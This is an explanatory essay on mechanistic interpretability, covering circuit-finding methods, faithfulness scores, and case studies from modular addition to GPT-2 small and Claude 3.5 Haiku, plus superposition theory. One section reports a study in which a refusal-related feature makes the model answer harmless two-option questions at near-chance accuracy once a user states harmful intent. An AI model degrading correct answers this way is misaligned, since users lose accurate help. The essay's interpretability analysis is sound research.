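# Why clean circuit-level explanations of neural networks are rare, and what limits how far they generalise

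## What a circuit-level explanation is and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows, and researchers have to work it out by examining its internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Most work has the narrower aim of finding the parts of a network that produce one behaviour, how they connect and what each one does. Researchers call these parts and their connections a circuit. Short, complete and reliable explanations of circuits exist mostly for small networks and narrow tasks, and researchers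 disagree about why.

### Inside a transformer

Much of the disagreement concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of them that later circuit research has built on. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in:

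$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model assigns tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, collects information from the ones with high weight, and adds a processed copy to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP handles each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation. It then adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap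 (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

The model adds all these contributions together, so a researcher can measure how much any head or neuron pushed the output in a given direction. Measuring how the parts affect each other is harder, because later parts respond nonlinearly to earlier ones.

### Looking for a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from research on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weighted connections between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) used a coarser definition, in which the parts are whole attention heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with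 "Mary".

A circuit-level explanation starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that isolate it. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They also built a contrasting set of sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name stood out as the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists the remaining steps of the manual method: deciding how finely to divide the network, locating the parts that matter, interpreting them and evaluating the result.

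Researchers locate the parts of a circuit by intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which overwrites a part's activation with an uninformative value and lets the rest of the model run. The obvious value, zero, is arbitrary, and later parts may depend on the ablated part's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they switched to each head's average output over the three-name sentences, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar of the template.

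Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher

1. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt to see the normal answer;
3. runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation overwritten by its saved Louvre value.

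If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten part carries information about the landmark. Overwriting each part in turn shows where that information travels, but this method detects only what differs between the two prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models trained to have few connections. In one of its tasks, both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name to the end of the prompt.

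Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of patching that changes only what one head sends to one chosen recipient. They first found a few late heads that directly raise the correct name's logit, then the heads that steer those, then the heads that detect a repeated name. The finished circuit had 26 heads, and they interpreted it as an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

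To show that the late heads copy names, Wang and colleagues fed single names through the heads' weights and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for important connections. Later methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all the connections at once. These methods identify parts and connections, but researchers still have to work out separately what the parts do.

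### Testing a circuit

The standard score is faithfulness. The researcher keeps the circuit running, ablates everything else and compares the result with the full model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version that also subtracts what is left when the whole network is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit alone} - \text{everything ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{everything ablated}}$$

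Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, the circuit alone has 3.5, and the model with everything ablated has 0. Faithfulness is then (3.5 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.875. If the ablated model instead had a logit difference of 2.0 in favour of the right answer, the same circuit would score only (3.5 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.75.

Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a faithfulness of 0.875 is a bigger loss than it looks. A logit difference of 4.0 makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as the wrong one, while 3.5 makes it about 33 times as probable. The average can also hide larger failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 7.0 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit's average is again 3.5 and its faithfulness 0.875, even though it gives the right and wrong answers equal probability on the second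 prompt. Faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that a different choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

In GPT-2 small, the full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the real circuit's was 0.46 lower. Wang and colleagues reported this as 87% of the model's performance, without subtracting a baseline.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself. The circuit should also be necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated and everything else is left running. Arora and colleagues measure necessity with the same formula and call the score completeness. A perfect circuit scores 0. If the invented model kept a logit difference of 1.0 without its circuit, the score would be 0.25, which suggests that parts outside the circuit can also produce some of the behaviour.

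A single component can also be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If a behaviour needs two parts to be right at once, as in an AND gate, repairing only one of them in a run on a corrupted prompt achieves nothing, while damaging either one in a normal run breaks the behaviour. If either part is enough, as in an OR gate, repairing one restores the behaviour, while damaging one has no effect because the other still works. Wang and colleagues found a case of the second kind. When they ablated all the main name-copying heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little then copied the name instead. That experiment alone would have made the main heads look unimportant.

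So they added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst choices found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. A circuit can therefore be 87% faithful and still leave out much of what the model can fall back on when heads are removed.

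An explanation should also predict something new. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the right name, again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the wrong name, the figure was 0.4%. These results support the proposed circuit, though Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing about it.

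Predicting the effects of interventions is a stricter test of an explanation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a researcher who understands a component should be able to predict the downstream effects of switching it off or on. A related test is to rebuild the component. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how an image model detects curves, and the copy responded much like the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, sets four conditions for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the analysis.

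### What makes an explanation clean

A circuit account is clean when it meets four demands:

- It is small enough for a person to follow from input to output.
- It is described in full, with a stated job for every part.
- It is true across the whole task, including inputs unlike the ones used to find it.
- It predicts what interventions will do.

These often conflict, since adding parts usually raises faithfulness but makes the account longer. Narrowing the task makes everything else easier, which is one reason to check how a study chose its prompts. The GPT-2 small circuit includes only 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position, but its description has a large gap because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

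In published work, researchers often conflate three achievements that need different evidence: finding where a computation happens, saying what it computes, and showing that the account holds beyond the prompts used. A made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates the differences. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". Patching can show that the head and the neuron matter, but showing that the head copies the previous word requires a separate test, because that is a claim about what the head computes. Neither result shows what the same neuron does in a text about chemistry, because patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts tested. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as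 conclusions.

### Neurons, SAE features and transcoder features

How small a circuit is depends on what counts as one part. An attention head or a whole MLP layer may do many things at once, so fine-grained work needs smaller units. Neurons are the obvious choice because the model already has them, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

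Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the overlap. An SAE is a small second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. The entries, called SAE features, then serve as the parts of the circuit.

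A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains that a penalty on total activity keeps most of its features inactive. A transcoder therefore imitates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-describes a state. This makes connections between features easier to analyse, because the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which researchers can calculate from the weights without any prompts. The strength of the connection between SAE features on either side of an MLP changes from input to input.

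Both methods replace the network with a substitute. Sharkey and colleagues report that models perform noticeably worse when SAE reconstructions replace their real activations, so a simple circuit of learned features may leave out parts of what the model uses. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network itself. Arora and colleagues, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, have recently renewed the case for neurons, arguing that they are much better units of analysis than most of the field had assumed.

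### Four answers to the question of rarity

The dispute over units is part of a wider one about why clean explanations are rare. One view is that networks themselves are hard to explain, because superposition spreads each feature over many neurons and makes each neuron represent many features. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are legible, and that weak tools and a misreading of the early evidence made them look tangled. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* attributes the difficulty to training conditions, and argues that a model made to work with few connections will develop circuits that people can follow. The last view is that the standard of explanation is at fault, because it requires finding the one true circuit behind a behaviour, while Makou and colleagues found that several different circuits can carry out the same computation.

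## Where clean circuits have been found, and what the cases share

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small meets only some of the four requirements for a clean explanation. The explanation of a much smaller network comes closer to meeting all four, partly because the network performs only one task, adding two numbers modulo 113.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 when the total reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then assigns a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, with about 230,000 weights in total.

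The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on all the others, so they could check the whole task rather than a sample. The network soon got every training question right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. This did not happen without weight decay or some other regularisation.

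To add two numbers modulo 113, a person would add them and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead uses a four-step method that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

1. The embedding (the table of starting vectors) turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$, and $b$ into those of $\beta = 2\pi k b/113$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the input runs from 0 to 113.
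2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together and combine the products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = 2\pi k c/113$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

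4. The network adds up these cosines over a few frequencies, and the total is the logit for $c$.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when $c$ equals $a+b$ after wrapping, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

The arithmetic can be done by hand with modulus 7. If $a=3$ and $b=5$, the sum is 8, which wraps to 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and 5 becomes −0.223 and −0.975. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which represents 1. Comparing that angle with each candidate answer gives the scores in the first row below. The second row repeats the calculation at frequency 2, where each step is two sevenths of a turn.

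| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone is enough to identify the right answer, which scores 1 while its neighbours score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' to 0.40, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The extra frequencies matter much more with modulus 113, where a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost equal to the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

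Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They broke the weights down into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the map's size left over. The formula in step 4, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits across all inputs and answers.

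The interventions had the effects expected from the algorithm. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the loss, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The unexplained part of the logits was therefore slightly harmful, whereas most circuits lose some performance when researchers ablate everything else. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

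The account is less exact inside the MLP. A simple formula in one frequency captures more than 85% of the variance of 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons have no such description. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. Still, a few lines of trigonometry cover the whole task and predict the effects of ablation. That trigonometry was already known, and without it a researcher would have had no obvious way to connect the wavy responses of 512 neurons.

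### Curve detectors, 2020 and 2021

The earlier cases are less complete, and the first comes from an image model. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Each neuron responds to curves facing a particular way, although the network was not explicitly trained to detect curves.

They chose curves partly for convenience. Researchers can draw as many artificial curves as they need, and they can trace every connection back to the pixels because the neurons are close to the input. Drawn curves with the right orientation and radius raised a neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, while colour and brightness made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing one neuron's responses to them. The images that neuron responded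 to most strongly were almost all curves.

However, the neuron is active at about 11% of the image positions it covers, and usually weakly. When the team weighted each image by the strength of the response, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to their own labelling, since closer inspection often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That is plausible, but it means the 55% depends on how broadly one defines a curve.

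*Curve Circuits*, published by the same group in January 2021, describes how earlier layers build the detectors. The group tested this description with the hand-built copy mentioned earlier, a demanding kind of test that few explanations of any network have passed. The copy matched the original detectors across a range of radii and orientations.

Several things remained unexplained. The ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations, which neurons for double curves partly filled. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find more curve detectors in those gaps, ones that nobody had found by looking at single neurons. Barely visible changes to a curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded to short lines at right angles to the curve, and *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations for this but doesn't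 choose one. Even a perfect account of the ten neurons wouldn't explain how the classifier classifies any photograph, because it would cover only one feature that the classifier uses.

Understanding the curve neurons also took the team months rather than the week they had planned, though they say they grasped the basics at first glance.

### Induction heads, 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues found the first well-understood circuit in a transformer in 2021, in models that had two attention layers and no MLPs. It continues repeated sequences. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the text has already shown that "sat" can follow "cat", and the circuit uses this in two steps:

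1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" then carries a record that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in the next layer looks for a position with that record. It attends to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

The second head is called an induction head. The rule does not depend on the specific tokens, so it also works on random sequences that the model was not trained on.

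Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much of a model's behaviour this circuit explains. Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Across models of many sizes, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) in a short window early in training, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if the mechanism needs two steps. When the architecture was altered so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models showed the growth in in-context learning too.

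Knowing how the circuit works also lets us predict a mistake. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, so induction heads should wrongly favour "Dursley" there. Models did become worse at predicting that first "Potter" once they had formed induction heads.

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Their evidence was weaker for larger models. MLPs can interact with attention, which makes ablations harder to interpret, and the team could not work out the mechanism of induction heads in any model with MLPs. They had no ablations for their largest models and relied mainly on correlations. In a later experiment on a synthetic task, reported in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing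 the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but not in one with 3 billion.

To search large models for induction heads, Olsson and colleagues had to define them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. As a result, the term refers to a known circuit in a two-layer model but only to a behaviour in a large one. In a 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the test also matched words between English, French and German sentences, and one of them sorted lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by type. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads used a more abstract version of the same mechanism but could not show it. They had also seen signs that induction heads in GPT-2 are built differently, using the positions of tokens.

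Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied the simple case in more depth in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. This makes the explanation more exact, but the model it covers is even less like ordinary models.

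### The indirect object in GPT-2 small, 2022

Wang and colleagues extended this work to a language model that had not been built for interpretability research. They chose the task because it occurs in real language and a simple rule solves it. In the Mary and John example, two groups of heads detect the repetition at the second "John". Four other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-copying heads away from "John".

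One of the two groups consists of induction heads, whose output here gives later heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues separated the name from its position by building prompts in which only one of them changed. Altering the position signal from the detecting heads lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the four carrying heads directly. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads pass on the name's position more than the name itself, which the rule that solves the task does not imply.

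Wang and colleagues left more than the MLPs unexplained. Two heads make the right answer less likely, and the team could only speculate that these heads lower the model's loss when it is wrong. They did not know why the backup heads exist, but guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour networks with spares. They also skipped some checks on the detecting heads for lack of time. The faithfulness score was not enough to determine which heads belonged in the circuit, because a smaller version without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the complete circuit did.

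Scoring by logit difference also narrows the task, because anything that raises both names equally cancels out. The circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but much less about why it predicts a name there at all. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the prompts, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which measured success differently, puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

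### Two partial successes in a commercial model, 2025

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, is far harder to study. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. In one of their prompts, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has used 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out all of these lengths.

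Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the count together. Each attends back to the last line break, and its output roughly reflects the number of tokens since then, at about four characters each, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Adding heads from the second layer raises the R² to 0.97.

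The model stores the number of characters in the current line as a position along a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation between the averages. Later attention heads rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes them attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates most cases that need a new line from those that do not.

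The interventions support this account. Overwriting the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line, and deleting those dimensions did serious damage only where a line break came next. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that compare two versions of a program. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the line-break prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tested, most had a moderate effect, and most of the few that did serious damage were related to code. Nobody would probably have thought to try "@@" without looking at the heads, so this result is stronger evidence than the one Wang and colleagues got with repeated names in GPT-2 small.

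Gurnee and colleagues list many things they did not study, including how the model infers the line width from earlier lines and how it handles uncertainty and words of several tokens. They relied on learned features to describe how the model chooses the next word, and did not find a simpler description. They give no figure for how much of the whole behaviour they explained.

The other study, on "harm pressure", appeared in November 2025 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a test set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

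The researchers checked whether the statement had changed which option the model represented as correct. In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option. But the attention heads that normally carry the right option forward now attended about equally to both options, often slightly more to the wrong one. A feature that is usually active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative was interfering with these heads. Subtracting this feature's direction from the activations raised accuracy to 93%, undoing about 87% of the drop.

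With two options, 48.1% accuracy is close to chance. This fits scrambled attention better than a mechanism that reliably picks the wrong option, which would push accuracy towards zero. The researchers found a mechanism that controls most of the behaviour, but they did not fully describe what activates it. The refusal feature appears to act on features that detect harm, but suppressing the identified harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answers. Strengthening it on the wrong option did, with accuracy reaching up to 81%. The researchers suspect that many layers contribute to detecting harm, and they found that part of the interference came from activity their learned features did not capture.

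### What the cases have in common

| Case | Model | Form of the task | Possible answers | Mathematical description beforehand? | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One layer, about 230,000 weights | Two numbers and an equals sign | 113 | Yes, trigonometric identities | 95% of the variance in the logits |
| Curve detectors | InceptionV1, ten neurons | Photographs and drawn curves | None; each neuron gives a strength of response | Yes, for the shapes; none for the network's method | 55% of one neuron's total response, by hand labelling |
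| Induction heads | Attention-only, up to six layers | Text with repeated sequences | Any token | No, but the rule fits in a sentence | Almost all in-context learning in these models |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | 15 sentence templates | Two names, as scored | No, but a simple rule solves it | 87% of the logit difference |
| Line breaks | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Prose wrapped at fixed widths | Line break or not | Yes, for the arithmetic; none for the curves | No overall figure |
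| Harm pressure | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 129 questions with a statement of intent | Two | No | One feature undoes about 87% of the drop in accuracy |

The percentages in the last column have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The 95% for modular addition covers every possible input, while the 87% for indirect object identification is an average over templated sentences.

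In every case the researchers knew the correct output and could generate inputs that varied one thing at a time, such as the orientation of a curve or the width of a line. Much of the structure also repeats, so a short description can cover many parts. The addition network runs one calculation at five frequencies, the curve neurons apply one method at ten orientations, and the line-break heads perform one rotation with different offsets. A behaviour built from many unlike parts would need a long description even if each part were easy to understand.

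The form of the answer also matters, because a score such as the logit difference needs two known tokens to compare at a single position. None of these studies explains how a model writes a paragraph, where many continuations are acceptable and each token changes what can follow.

### How researchers choose tasks

These features partly reflect how researchers choose tasks. Wang and colleagues wanted a task that a simple rule would solve. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* justifies its choice of the same task by the one-token answer, which is easy to score, and the template, which varies in controlled ways. It could also build on earlier work on the circuit, which is another reason a few tasks attract so many studies. Gurnee and colleagues recommend behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms.

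Studying tasks that seem likely to have a short explanation is a sensible way to learn how networks can work. Wang and colleagues compare it to biologists' use of model organisms, where close study of one species teaches lessons about others. But it makes the published cases a poor sample for judging how common clean circuits are, because success on these tasks is weak evidence about the tasks researchers passed over.

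Unsuccessful attempts seldom become papers, so even that success rate is unknown. Some successful studies do report failures, however. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the line-break mechanism by patching activations and by training probes, simple models that read a chosen quantity from the activations. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately, and only the learned features showed them what to look for. If they had stopped there, their failure might have looked like evidence that large models are too tangled to explain. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with the most direct effect on the answer did not attend to either name. They left this to future work.

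The cases also differ in too many ways to show what makes a circuit clean. The addition network is the smallest language-style model in the table, has the narrowest task and the best-known mathematics, and was trained with strong weight decay. GPT-2 small differs from it in all these respects. Researchers would have to vary one condition while holding the others fixed to tell the causes apart. Measuring how rare clean circuits are would require drawing tasks at random and reporting every attempt, which none of these studies set out to do.

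## The view that the networks themselves resist explanation

Ordinary training adjusts a language model's weights to make its predictions more accurate, whether or not people can understand the result. If a tangled arrangement of weights predicts slightly better than a tidy one, training will tend to produce the tangled one. On this view, clean circuits are rare because the most accurate solution is seldom easy to understand. The network trained on addition modulo 113 would be an exception, because a few lines of trigonometry happen to solve its task.

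### How sparse features share dimensions

Superposition is the best-known reason to expect a tangle. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors in the restored list more heavily for more important features.

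When the network had five features to store in two dimensions, the number it stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose two features share one dimension, with weights of +1 and −1. If only the first is active, with value 1, the stored number is 1. The outputs are then 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so both are correct. If both features are active, they cancel and the network loses both. When each is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on only 1% of inputs. Reserving the dimension for one feature would lose the other on 10%. Without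 the ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error. Elhage and colleagues found that linear networks never store more features than they have dimensions.

Larger spaces have much more room. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The price is interference. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation vector points in that feature's direction. Suppose $k$ other features are active, each with size 1 and a random direction. Each adds an error that averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Independent errors partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up:

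$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{k \times \frac{1}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 10 other features active in 1,000 dimensions, the noise is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. An active feature reads as about 1 ± 0.1 and an inactive one as about 0 ± 0.1, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them easily. With 250 others active, the noise is 0.5 and the same threshold often fails.

The number of stored features does not appear in the formula, because inactive features add no noise, but storing more of them creates more chances for an inactive feature to cross the threshold. At a noise of 0.1, the chance is roughly one in 3.5 million for each feature, so a network that stored a million features would make a false reading about once every three or four inputs. Rare features can therefore be packed together with few errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that common and important features tend to get cleaner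 directions.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks. If so, the clean circuits are in the simulated network, and researchers have to reconstruct that network before they can understand the circuits.

The evidence for superposition in full-size models is indirect. The toy networks reproduce some familiar observations, such as pure and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and represents two features along directions diagonal to them, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks, and Cammarata rejects the superposition account altogether.

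Superposition is not inevitable. In the toy networks it appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, and a penalty on the hidden layer's activity removed it but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected the increase in loss to be large in a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because so much of the information such a model stores is rarely relevant.

### Computing with overlapping features

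A circuit has to combine features as well as store them, and in superposition combining them is harder. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit for networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, such as "the text is French and it is about law". Different lists of ANDs need different weights, and specifying a list of $m$ ANDs takes roughly $m \log m$ bits. A network with $n$ neurons per layer has about $n^2$ weights per layer, so it can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. For 1,000 neurons that is on the order of 100,000, leaving constants aside. The number of features the same neurons could store grows exponentially with $n$.

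The limit is still far above one feature per neuron, and Adler and Shavit designed a network that nearly reaches it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives another design, in which a single layer computes many more ANDs than it has neurons. These designs prove that such weights exist, but training might not find them.

Researchers have argued over one small test of this, in which a network with 50 neurons seemed to have learned to compute 100 separate functions, each applying ReLU to one input. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the apparent success to the network's design, which accidentally mixed other inputs into the target answers. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computed 50 functions and ignored the rest.

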